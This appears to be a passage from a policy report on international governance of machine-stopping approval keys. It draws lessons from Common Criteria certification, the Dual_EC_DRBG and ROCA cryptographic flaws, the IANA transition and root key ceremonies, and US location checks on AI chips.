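It would be indefensible for a hospital device such as a ventilator to shut down over lapsed or withdrawn approval while a patient is using it. The device should continue the treatment under the last approved rules and refuse only new functions. If the rules block a treatment, a doctor should be able to override them, with a record that others can examine later. The risk of abuse is modest, because a doctor who wanted to harm a patient would have easier ways to do it. Updates should go first to devices that are not in use.

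A power grid can fail if too many machines change their behaviour at once. Continental Europe's grid is designed to withstand a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts, which is the full output of 600,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts each. A single expired certificate that shut down more than that could cause a loss the grid was not built to handle. Inverters and relays should therefore keep their last approved settings when a licence lapses, and engineers on site should be able to operate them by hand. Keeping the old settings means that a revoked rule stays in force for longer. The utility could reduce that risk by blocking remote commands while leaving automatic protection running. It should also stage both updates and revocations by region.

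An AI data centre is the best candidate for failing closed, because interrupting a training run usually wastes money but doesn't endanger lives. The chips could save their work, then refuse to start new training runs after a grace period of a few days. They might keep running already approved models for longer, since hospitals and emergency services may depend on them. A local override makes little sense if the rule exists to restrain the data centre's owner. Any emergency restart should need approval from outside the company, preferably from more than one country, since a single government could otherwise use a lapse in approval to shut down a rival's computing.

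## Common Criteria: who writes security standards and whose certificates count abroad

If restarting an AI data centre needed approval from more than one country, governments would have to trust one another's technical judgments. They already do this to a limited extent under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as routers, firewalls and passport chips. Members of its recognition arrangement accept some of each other's certificates. A certificate does not control the product, so a router keeps running after its certificate expires. The arrangement is still probably the best existing guide to how countries might recognise each other's approvals of proof-checking devices.

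### How a product gets its certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a router to governments.

1. A group of experts writes a protection profile, which lists the threats that this kind of product should resist and the requirements it must meet. The group behind the profile for network devices, ND iTC (2025), includes people from industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and universities.
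2. The company writes a security target, which names the exact version and configuration of the router and makes specific claims about its security. The claims often come from a protection profile, but the company can also write its own.
3. The company pays a licensed laboratory to study the design, test the router and try to break into it.
4. A certification body, traditionally a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.
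5. The certificate stays on a public list for five years, or longer if the company gets an extension.

In Common Criteria, the protection profile is the closest equivalent to the specification in a proof-checking device. European law treats these profiles as sensitive, and under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, only a public body, or a certifier with government approval for that particular profile, should certify one.

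Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more closely, not necessarily that the product has more protections. At EAL2 the laboratory sees basic design information and looks for fairly easy attacks. At EAL4 it also examines source code, and at EAL7 the developer has to supply a mathematical model of the design and proofs about it.

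Buyers often expect too much of a certificate. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, says in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) that a certificate covers only the vendor's own claims within a defined scope. Her team matched known flaws to certified products other than smartcards and found that about six in ten of the flaws had become public after certification. Laboratories could not have caught all of these, since attackers invent new methods over five years. But companies choose and pay their laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient, and the certification body has to notice when they are.

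### Who issues certificates and who only accepts them

Some members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) issue certificates, while others only accept them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 issuers, including the United States, Germany, France, India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Qatar. Belgium and Jordan joined in December 2024, followed by Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus in mid-2025, all as members that only accept certificates. This brought the total to 36, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. China and Russia were not among them. The total may have risen since, because the organisers of a conference in Rome scheduled a signing ceremony for new members on 29 September 2026.

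Ukraine hopes to become an issuer, according to ICTIP, the institute that represents it. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it thought evaluating individual products mattered less than good development and a quick response to threats. It still accepts other members' certificates.

Members automatically recognize certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which an international group has written and the members have endorsed. They treat any other certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2. Fox-IT, which investigated DigiNotar, makes a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024) lists the diode's 2023 Dutch certificate at EAL7, which other members treat as EAL2.

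Before 2014 the arrangement covered all certificates up to EAL4. In a vision statement, the CCRA (2012) said that shared profiles would help make evaluations repeatable and comparable. Two members objected to the EAL2 limit for certificates not based on such profiles. The limit suggests that most members doubted that thorough evaluations in different countries were equivalent.

The CCRA also has a national security exception, under which members need not recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information. European countries had a similar agreement, SOG-IS (1999), with the same exception. The CCRA's members agreed that it has no binding legal effect, so a company cannot go to court to enforce a certificate that a member ignores. Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026), which reports that India will lead the standard's technical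 board until April 2028, nevertheless calls the CCRA a treaty.

A member that recognises a certificate doesn't have to buy the product. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. In April 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian company Positive Technologies for supporting Russian intelligence, an accusation the company denied. In June Spain certified a firewall made by the company. This didn't contradict the sanctions, because the certificate covered claims about the firewall and not the company's conduct.

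Several certification bodies belong to intelligence agencies. The NSA runs the American one, Canada's is part of its signals intelligence agency, and Spain's is part of its national intelligence centre. These agencies employ some of the people best at finding security flaws, but they have reasons to keep some flaws secret.

### Europe's new scheme

The European agreement, SOG-IS, went further than the CCRA. Its members recognised certificates up to EAL4, and up to EAL7 for smartcards and some tamper-resistant hardware. The European Union has replaced it with a single scheme, EUCC. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025. A certificate from one member state counts in all of them, as with qualified website certificates under eIDAS.

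*302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, explains the change. National schemes could not issue new certificates after 27 February 2026, and CSEC expected private companies to take over. But the CCRA requires a government to issue certificates or supervise whoever does. Its members therefore agreed in March 2025 that a government body could license private certifiers and review each certificate before it carries the CCRA mark. If the government body finds a problem, it withholds the mark, but the European certificate remains valid, so a router could have a certificate that counts in Portugal but not in Japan.

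A non-EU country needs a mutual recognition agreement with the EU for its certificates to count under EUCC. The law (EUR-Lex, 2025) requires the country to have an independent public authority that can investigate and impose penalties, a procedure for handling flaws, and an effective legal remedy for people who complain. No country appears to have concluded such an agreement by December 2026. EU governments may continue older arrangements for a limited period, so American and Japanese certificates still have some value in Europe, but they are not EUCC certificates.

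EUCC has an unusually good check on the certifiers. Any body that issues certificates at the higher of EUCC's two assurance levels must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. The assessors normally visit the body and interview evaluators at its laboratories. If the body does not fix the problems they find, a group of national authorities can publish a negative opinion along with the assessors' report. A certification authority for proof-checking devices could accept the same kind of inspection without giving the inspectors its key.

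European governments have also argued about whether certification should cover political risks, such as a foreign state's legal power over a cloud company. The Commission's January 2026 draft of a new Cybersecurity Act would limit certification to technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The Dutch certifier TrustCB issued an EUCC certificate for Huawei routers in November 2025, although Sweden had barred Huawei from its 5G networks five years earlier. Limiting certification to technical risks seems sensible, because a laboratory can test a router but has no special ability to judge the Chinese government.

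### China's separate requirements

China has adopted the Common Criteria text as a national standard, GB/T 18336, so its disagreement with the CCRA's members is mainly about who should evaluate products. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, listed types of network equipment and security products must pass certification or testing by an approved Chinese institution before sale. Some encryption products also need a Chinese certificate under a separate law, and a German certificate satisfies neither requirement.

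In 2009 China planned to require certification for 13 kinds of security product. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected, partly because companies feared having to show their source code to laboratories that might pass it to Chinese competitors. China postponed the rule for a year and limited it to government purchases. In December 2023 a Chinese state evaluation centre published a list of processors it considered secure and reliable, all from Chinese companies. This probably had as much to do with promoting Chinese industry as with security.

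The Chinese government argues that no country should let foreign governments decide what is safe for its important networks. CCRA members accept a narrower version of that argument, since they make an exception for classified information.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: an approved design with a suspected backdoor

The best evidence for distrusting foreign standards is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers used to make secret keys. The NSA designed it and promoted it to standards bodies. It became part of the international standard ISO/IEC 18031 in 2005 and the NIST standard SP 800-90 in 2006.

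The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number, s. Each output is the x-coordinate of sQ with the first 16 bits dropped. The x-coordinate of sP then becomes the next secret number.

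The danger is that whoever chose the points could have started with Q, picked a number d and set P = dQ. A person who knows d can predict the generator:

1. They obtain one output and try all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities for the missing bits. One of these gives the point sQ. (The curve has two points with that x-coordinate, but either one works.)
2. They multiply each candidate by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number.
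3. They use each result to predict the next output and keep the one that matches.

From then on they can predict every number the generator produces, and any keys made from those numbers, until it takes in fresh randomness. Nobody else can feasibly work out d from P and Q.

The standard did not explain how the NSA had chosen Q. Emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked about this in 2004. A contributor to the standard replied that Q could have come from a public procedure, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and did not allow him to discuss it publicly.

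In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a cryptography conference that such a backdoor was possible, but they did not accuse anyone of having built one. That November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier publicly advised people not to use the generator, but NIST kept it. An appendix to the standard explained how to create other points, which would have removed the danger, but manufacturers that wanted the generator certified for US government use had to use the published ones.

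In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of the one containing the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the generator within days, and dropped it from the final revised standard in 2015. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products under a $10 million NSA contract. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

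Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew d. Its research director, Michael Wertheimer, in 2015 called the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 warning "regrettable", but did not admit to a backdoor. The design was useful to other attackers. The network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls that year, and researchers showed that somebody had replaced the Q that Juniper used, probably to decrypt customers' traffic.

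Even if a manufacturer had proved that its device followed the standard, anyone who knew d could still have predicted the device's keys. A transparency log would not have helped much, because P and Q were already public and readers had no way to find d. A certification authority should therefore reject any specification that contains an unexplained constant. Specification writers can avoid suspicion by using a hash function to derive each constant from a simple public phrase, which leaves them almost no freedom to choose a value that suits them.

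### ROCA: a certified chip that failed in many countries

A certified product can also be insecure even when its specification is good. The German chipmaker Infineon supplied its security chips with software for making RSA keys. An RSA key depends on two large prime numbers that nobody else can guess. To save time, Infineon's software used only primes of the form kM + (65537ᵃ mod M), where k and a vary and M is the product of many small primes (the first 126 primes for a 2,048-bit key). So few primes have this form that an attacker can recover them from the public key.

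Researchers, most of them at Masaryk University, discovered the flaw and told Infineon in February 2017. They named it ROCA and estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in computing, and a 1,024-bit key less than $100. Chips with the flaw had been on the market since at least 2012, some with Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 or above. Infineon kept the code secret, but the researchers found the pattern by studying keys the chips produced.

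The chips were in laptops, login devices and the identity cards of several countries, including Slovakia and Spain. Estonia was particularly exposed because its citizens use their cards to sign contracts, see medical records and vote online. In a country of 1.3 million people, about 750,000 Estonian cards had the flaw.

Estonian officials learned of the problem on 30 August, almost seven months after Infineon did, and told the public on 5 September. They let people vote online with the cards in October's local elections, judging that a large-scale attack would be too expensive. On the night of 3 November, after the researchers had published their method, the government suspended the certificates on cards that still had the weak keys. The cards remained valid as ordinary identity documents. Many owners could repair them from home, because the chip could also make elliptic-curve keys, which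 the flaw did not affect. No one is known to have misused an Estonian card through ROCA.

Estonia accused the card's supplier, Gemalto, of failing to warn it and sought up to €152 million. They settled in 2021 for €2.2 million.

EUCC now requires a company that learns of a possible flaw in a certified component to tell the holders of certificates for products that depend on it. National authorities must share information about serious flaws, and a certificate is withdrawn if nobody can fix the flaw. But the company does the first analysis itself, within whatever time is "appropriate" to the danger, so a slow or reluctant company could still leave governments uninformed for months.

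A similar flaw in a widely recognised proof-checking chip would force every country to choose at the same time between revoking the chip, which would stop the machines that use it, and continuing to rely on a faulty safeguard. An authority should therefore know which products contain each certified component, and should require manufacturers to report suspected flaws to every affected country by a fixed deadline.

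### What could countries recognise?

Countries would not have to accept or reject a foreign proof-checking device as a whole. They could recognise four parts of the approval separately.

| Part | How another country could check it | Case for recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Read the code, rebuild it and recheck any proof of its correctness | Strong |
| Manufacturing | Inspect the factory, take sample chips apart and test their output | Good, if inspectors have access |
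| Specification | Compare it with its own laws and assessment of the risks | Weak, unless the country helped to write it |
| Individual approval | Verify the signature and repeat the review | Depends on the harm a mistake could do |

Countries could most easily accept each other's certificates for the proof checker, because it is small and has the same purpose everywhere. Certificates for manufacturing are harder to accept, since a country may receive sound source code but a chip that has been tampered with. Joint inspections would help, and the discovery of the ROCA vulnerability shows that outsiders can sometimes find a fault by testing a chip's output.

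For individual approvals, a country might automatically accept a foreign signature that tightens a rule for a DNA synthesiser, but do its own review before accepting one that loosens the rule.

A machine-checked proof needs no recognition agreement, because a computer in Beijing that runs the same checker on the same specification and proof will get the same answer as one in Washington. A Common Criteria evaluation depends much more on the skill and honesty of a laboratory, so countries could accept each other's machine-checked proofs more easily than they now accept each other's EAL7 certificates.

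A government can recheck a proof and still not know whether the specification was a good choice. Suppose a manufacturer proves that its drone will never fly above 120 metres. Every country can confirm the proof, but it doesn't help a country that wants a limit of 50 metres. The choice of specification depends on how much risk people will accept, which activities they value and whom they fear, and governments disagree about all of these. Even governments with the same aims could disagree about whether the specification's model of the world is accurate.

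One solution is for each country to write its own specification and for a shared device to require a proof of both. The drone would then stay below 50 metres in both countries. Neither government could loosen the other's rule, but either could ground the drone by writing a rule that nothing satisfies. Alternatively, states could jointly approve a single text. Any country bound by that text would want to help write it, including countries that issue no certificates. Common Criteria allows this in principle, and Britain still contributes to protection profiles. But a government needs experts to take part, and many of the countries that only accept certificates have few to spare.

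## The internet's root: how US oversight of IANA ended and who holds the key now

Under Common Criteria, each issuing country has its own certifier, and other countries decide how much to trust it. The internet's domain name system can't work that way, because everyone needs the same answer about who runs .com. One organisation therefore keeps the master list. The US government supervised that organisation until 2016, when it voluntarily gave up the role, which states rarely do with infrastructure that other countries depend on.

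### The root zone and its keepers

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. A person's computer sends each name to a resolver, a lookup server usually run by an internet provider. The resolver starts from the root zone, a small file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org, .de or .ru, and the servers responsible for it. Twelve organisations run the root servers, which give out copies of the file. If somebody deleted .de from the root zone, .de websites would keep running, but after about two days most people could no longer find them.

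The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the contents of the root zone. It also gives blocks of network addresses to regional registries and keeps lists of the numbers that internet protocols use. IANA is a set of tasks that ICANN, a nonprofit founded in California in 1998, took on under a contract with the US Commerce Department. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, edits and distributes the root zone.

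| Task | Until 30 September 2016 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Checking requests to change the root zone | ICANN, under a US government contract | An ICANN affiliate, under a contract with ICANN |
| Authorising each change | The Commerce Department | No separate body |
| Editing and distributing the file | Verisign, under an agreement with the Commerce Department | Verisign, under a contract with ICANN |
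| Operating the root key | ICANN, to the Commerce Department's requirements | The same ICANN affiliate |

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, mostly confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, acknowledged in 2014 that the American role had not been very "hands-on", but noted that governments had been arguing about it for more than a decade. They had some reason to argue, because in 2005 a department official asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain for pornography, after thousands of Americans complained. ICANN did not approve it until 2011.

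### From the announcement to the last day

On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it would hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups that take part in ICANN and similar bodies. It asked ICANN to organise a proposal that had broad support and would strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the DNS secure and stable, satisfy IANA's customers, and keep the internet open. NTIA also ruled out any replacement led by a government or an intergovernmental organisation.

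That last condition was aimed mainly at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that Russia, China and some other countries wanted to have more power over the internet. It also made the plan easier to defend in Washington. The early reactions collected by ICANN (2014) included a statement from Congress that the contract should "under no circumstances" go to a government.

NTIA presented the transition as the last step of a privatisation planned since 1997. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which began in June 2013, also influenced its timing. That October, the heads of ICANN and other internet organisations called for IANA to become more international, and the United States was finding its special position harder to justify.

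IANA's three groups of customers, for names, network addresses and protocols, each wrote a plan, and a committee combined them. A second group worked on how to hold ICANN to account, because NTIA's power to withhold the contract had been the main outside check on ICANN, and nobody would have that power once NTIA withdrew. NTIA had used it in March 2012, when it rejected ICANN's first bid to renew the contract, then awarded the contract that July after ICANN made a better bid. The work took longer than planned, so NTIA extended the contract by a year, to 30 September 2016. ICANN delivered the proposals in March 2016 and NTIA accepted them in June.

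Senator Ted Cruz, who led the opposition in Congress, argued that authoritarian governments would gain influence over ICANN and use it to censor the internet, and that only Congress could give away government property. Technology companies and many civil society groups answered that ICANN does not control what websites publish, and that a delay would help the countries that wanted UN control. Cruz was right that governments would gain a formal vote in one of the new checks, but NTIA's approval of root zone changes had never protected speech on websites.

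Congress had barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role during the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years. In September 2016 opponents tried and failed to add another block to a spending bill. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that the transition was unlikely to involve government property. On 28 September Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in a federal court in Texas, claiming that the transition gave away public property and endangered free speech. On 30 September Judge George Hanks refused to stop the transition. The contract expired at midnight, and the states dropped their case a few weeks later.

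### What replaced the contract

CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) quoted the political scientist Milton Mueller's warning that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy, and that "countervailing forces" would have to keep it in check. The reformers created three such checks on ICANN.

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a separate affiliate of ICANN, now carries out IANA's tasks. ICANN controls and funds PTI, so the separation does little to restrain ICANN day to day, but it makes the work easier to move elsewhere. If a review found that PTI was failing, the naming community could start a process to give the job to another operator. The address registries and the engineers who write internet protocols can end their own agreements with ICANN.

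The second check is the Empowered Community, a legal body through which five groups can act together. The groups represent the address registries, country domains such as .de, generic domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments. The Empowered Community can reject ICANN's budget or PTI's, block changes to the bylaws, and remove directors. To reject a budget or dismiss the whole board, four groups must agree and no more than one may object. If the board ignored a valid decision, the Empowered Community could take it to court in California.

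No director appears to have lost a seat this way. The threat alone may make the board listen, but many of the people who would have to carry it out work for companies that depend on ICANN's contracts. They have a stronger interest in keeping ICANN working than in making it fair to outsiders.

The third check, the independent review process, is open to anyone harmed by an ICANN decision. A panel of arbitrators decides whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws, and since 2016 its rulings have been binding. The domain seller Namecheap brought a case over ICANN's removal of price caps on .org in 2019. In December 2022, more than three years after the removal, a panel found that ICANN had broken its own transparency rules. A certification authority for proof-checking devices would need a much faster process for a manufacturer whose machines had stopped.

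### A key signing ceremony

Since 2010, signatures have let resolvers check that nobody has tampered with the root zone. The root key signs only a short list of keys, and Verisign uses its own key on that list to sign the rest of the zone.

ICANN's staff use the root key about four times a year, alternating between a site in Culpeper, Virginia, and one in El Segundo, California. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names all 14. They come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Sri Lanka, Chile and Iceland, and only one is American. None may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign.

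1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the keys it wants signed for the next quarter and sends it to IANA, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes.
2. Two staff members open two safes, each knowing the combination to only one. The first safe contains the hardware security modules, and the second contains the crypto officers' deposit boxes.
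3. Each officer present opens a box with a personal key, together with a second key that the staff member in charge holds. Inside is a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag. The officers check the serial numbers on the bags against the records.
4. Three officers' cards activate the module.
5. The staff confirm that Verisign's file is genuine. A Verisign representative may read out its hash, or the signing software may trace the file back to the previous one.
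6. The module signs nine versions of the key list, one for each ten-day period of the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so consecutive ones overlap.
7. The staff copy out the signatures for Verisign, switch off the module and return everything to the safes in new sealed bags.

The staff follow a public script. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) includes the recorded broadcast of the February 2026 ceremony and separate audit footage. IANA (2026) also reported that, for the sixteenth consecutive year, outside auditors had found no exceptions in the handling of the root key.

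The officers at the Culpeper ceremony in April 2025 came from Sweden, the Czech Republic, Zimbabwe and Chile, according to LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*. Seven other volunteers, one of them Chinese, hold shares of a recovery key. If the equipment at both sites failed, restoring the root key from backups would require five of these shares.

### What the volunteers can block

The volunteers have less power than news stories about "the people who hold the keys to the internet" suggest. They never handle the root key, and the staff do the signing. Five of the seven officers at one site could stop a ceremony there by staying away, but ICANN could hold it at the other site, where seven other officers have cards. Stopping the ceremony at both sites would take ten officers, five from each.

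Even then, the smartcards are inside ICANN's own buildings. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, and publishes it. ICANN's staff could therefore drill open the boxes and use the cards without any device stopping them, although they would be breaking the rule that makes the system trustworthy.

The Covid pandemic tested the key-signing arrangement in 2020. If nobody had signed the next quarter's keys, the old signatures would have expired in July, and resolvers that check signatures would have rejected the entire root zone. *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reports this warning from ICANN's board. IANA's options included drilling the boxes open and having volunteers send in their keys. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the cards without the volunteers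 present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

ICANN asked for the keys anyway. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that staff stood in for four volunteers who had sent theirs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) says the staff signed three calendar quarters' worth of keys in one session so that nobody would have to travel again soon. This was a sensible response to an emergency, and ICANN did it in public, but it also showed that the volunteers' presence is a custom that ICANN can suspend. Kühne recalls that an earlier ceremony that year had needed about 20 hours of drilling to get past a broken safe lock.

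The volunteers mainly make misuse hard to hide. If someone had used the cards between ceremonies, the volunteers would probably find a broken seal or the wrong serial number. They could then refuse to continue and publicly explain why. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) notes that no contract obliges them to serve, so ICANN has little power over them if they speak out.

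The volunteers have no say over what goes into the root zone. They approve Verisign's keys for the coming quarter, and Verisign can then use those keys to sign any version of the zone. If ICANN and Verisign agreed to delete a country's domain, they could do it the next day without a ceremony. A certification authority that split its root key among five countries would have the same weakness if the countries used it only to approve a working key, which a single company then used to sign specifications. Each keyholder should sign the specifications directly, or at least the most dangerous ones.

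In 2008 NTIA put out for comment a diagram of a stronger design, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several separate organisations would have held shares of the root key. The United States chose a single operator instead. Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues (2010), in *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator*, said that ICANN would manage the key to the "specific requirements of the U.S. Department of Commerce".

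### Changing the key everyone trusts

No higher key exists to certify a new root key, so the old key has to sign its replacement. IANA adds the new key to the root zone, and resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it after observing it there for 30 days. Others need a software update or a manual settings change. Once IANA starts signing with the new key, a resolver that still trusts only the old one can no longer verify any name, and its users lose access to most of the internet until somebody fixes it.

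ICANN planned the first key change for October 2017. Shortly beforehand, resolvers began reporting which keys they trusted, and some seemed to have only the old one. Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that these reports were unreliable. Some named keys that had never been used for the root, and several resolvers sharing one network address could appear to contradict each other. ICANN postponed the change by a year, to 11 October 2018, and it caused few disruptions.

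The second key change came eight years after the first, although IANA now aims to change the key every three years. IANA generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it when the maker of its hardware security modules ended support for them. It generated another in April 2024 and added it to the root zone in January 2025. Before the switch, two methods of measuring how widely the new key was trusted gave very different results.

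ICANN said in July 2026 that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted the new key. But a resolver may serve one person or several million, and many do not report their keys. In *Rolling the Root Key*, Huston (2026) tried to count users instead. Huston works at APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, which places tests in online advertisements. These tests made people's browsers look up names that should load only if their resolver trusted a particular key.

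In April 2026, 17% of users whose resolvers check signatures appeared to have a resolver that trusted the new key. When Huston added another lookup to make the test stricter, the figure fell to 12%, while 7% appeared to have a resolver that did not trust the key and the rest had no clear result. Huston called the low figure improbable and blamed the test, which depends on an error code that prompts a computer to try a different resolver.

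The switch on 11 October 2026 supports that explanation. If more than a third of the users with a clear result had lacked the new key, many people would have lost their connections. Instead, ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain.

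IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and can still go back to it until then. A certification authority should copy that three-month overlap, since it may be the only reliable way to find out which devices missed the change. It should also design devices to report the keys they trust unambiguously. Some devices will miss the revocation too. In March 2025, about 0.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the first root key, which IANA had revoked six years earlier.

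IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes a plan to keep each successor key in the root zone for about two years before its turn, so that it could take over early in an emergency, such as the theft of the current key. With a change every three years, resolvers would still have no successor to fall back on for about a year in each cycle.

The next change may be harder because it involves a new algorithm. The root key uses RSA. In February, ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) recommended moving to P-256, which uses shorter keys. Google has since dropped certificate authorities' P-256 keys from Chrome because of the threat from quantum computers, so ICANN's plan now looks out of date. A new key takes two years to introduce, which leaves little time for a second attempt.

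### How independent is ICANN?

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian domains and to have the root servers in Russia shut down. Ukraine argued that Russia was using these domains to spread propaganda and support its attacks. Two days later, ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused, saying that ICANN existed to keep the internet working and that its policies did not let it disconnect a country on its own initiative.

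ICANN was probably right to refuse Ukraine's request to delete .ru. Deletion would have cut ordinary Russians off from independent news sites and services such as email, while the Russian state could have set up its own copy of the root. Every other government would also have learned that its domain depended on ICANN's opinion of its conduct. The refusal is weak evidence of ICANN's independence, though, because Ukraine had no power over ICANN and the United States did not publicly back the request.

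The proposed sale of .org was a harder test. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities feared higher prices and censorship. The Internet Society said the money would fund its work and that Ethos had promised to limit price rises. The sale needed ICANN's consent, and in April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse. His office supervises nonprofits incorporated in the state, including ICANN, and he said it would take whatever action was necessary. Two weeks later ICANN's board rejected the sale, citing the registry's conversion into a business and the $360 million of debt it would take on.

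ICANN had good reasons for that decision, and most .org users welcomed it, though the registry complained that ICANN had overstepped its powers. Nobody outside the board can know how much Becerra's letter influenced the decision. But a state official elected only by Californians was able to threaten the body that manages the root, and no other country's charity regulator could have done so.

ICANN is also subject to American courts and sanctions. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea tried to seize those countries' domains as payment. A federal appeals court in Washington refused to allow this in August 2016, partly because a seizure would harm innocent users. ICANN needs licences from the US Treasury to sign contracts with people or organisations under sanctions, and in 2018 an ICANN working group recommended that ICANN seek a general licence. Brazil's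 government dissented from the group's report because it left ICANN under American jurisdiction.

The root key is also exposed, because both signing sites are in the United States. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the crypto officers, notes that government action could therefore keep foreign volunteers away. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* tells the volunteers to keep a valid passport and, where necessary, a US visa. The APNIC account suggests adding a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. That would be cheap, and it is hard to see a good reason not to do it.

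Legal immunity like that of some international organisations would protect ICANN from a hostile American government, but it could also leave the Empowered Community without the court in which it is supposed to enforce its decisions. A certification authority would likewise have to accept the courts of one country or rely on a treaty that created a tribunal to replace them.

### Would a government give up a key that stops machines?

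The United States could give up its role partly because the role was little use as a weapon. If it had ordered ICANN to delete Iran's domain, the organisations that run root servers and resolvers in other countries could have switched to a different copy of the root zone file. The order would have hurt Iran for a while and might have permanently ended American influence over the root. Since 2019, Russia has had a law that provides for a national version of the DNS.

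ICANN was also an obvious successor, since it had been doing the work for 18 years, and the government had declared in 1998 that its own role was temporary. ICANN, Verisign and both signing sites stayed in the United States, so American law lost little of its reach. NTIA only had to let the contract expire, while opponents needed a new law or a court order to stop the transition. They came fairly close to stopping it, even though the government's role was mostly clerical.

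A key that can stop machines would be much more useful to a government than the internet's root key. Device owners could not switch to another authority, as the organisations that run resolvers can, so the government could use the key against a rival without losing its control. Legislators would have a better argument than Cruz did that giving up the key would weaken national security. A government that held such a key would therefore be unlikely to give it up, except perhaps in exchange for a similar concession.

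It would be better to settle the matter before the devices are on sale and the key has that value. The founding agreement could set a fixed end date for any single government's control and put the successor to work from the start, so that nobody could later call it untested. It could also place the successor's key in the first devices, so that the authority wouldn't have to ask the departing government for a signature. A legislature could still pass a law to keep control, but it would have to act openly, and other countries would have time to stop buying the devices.

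## AI chips: US location checks and Chinese fears of a kill switch

The United States wants to keep its most powerful AI chips out of China, but smugglers keep getting them in. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, is therefore starting to require many foreign customers to run software that reports on their chips. Congress is also close to passing a law that would require some kind of check on every advanced chip sent abroad. Together, these measures give one country and one company growing power to supervise machines in other countries, though neither controls what a chip may compute. Chinese officials suspect that someone can already switch the machines off.

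### Measuring distance with a clock

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Officials can't trust coordinates from the chip itself, because its owner could easily falsify them.

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature came from that chip. Nobody could have prepared the answer in advance, because the number was random.
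4. The server halves the time, since the signal travelled both ways, and multiplies it by the speed of light. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, the distance light covers in the 5 milliseconds available each way. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger limit is safer because part of the route might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The chip is probably much closer than either limit, since cables rarely run straight and signing takes time.

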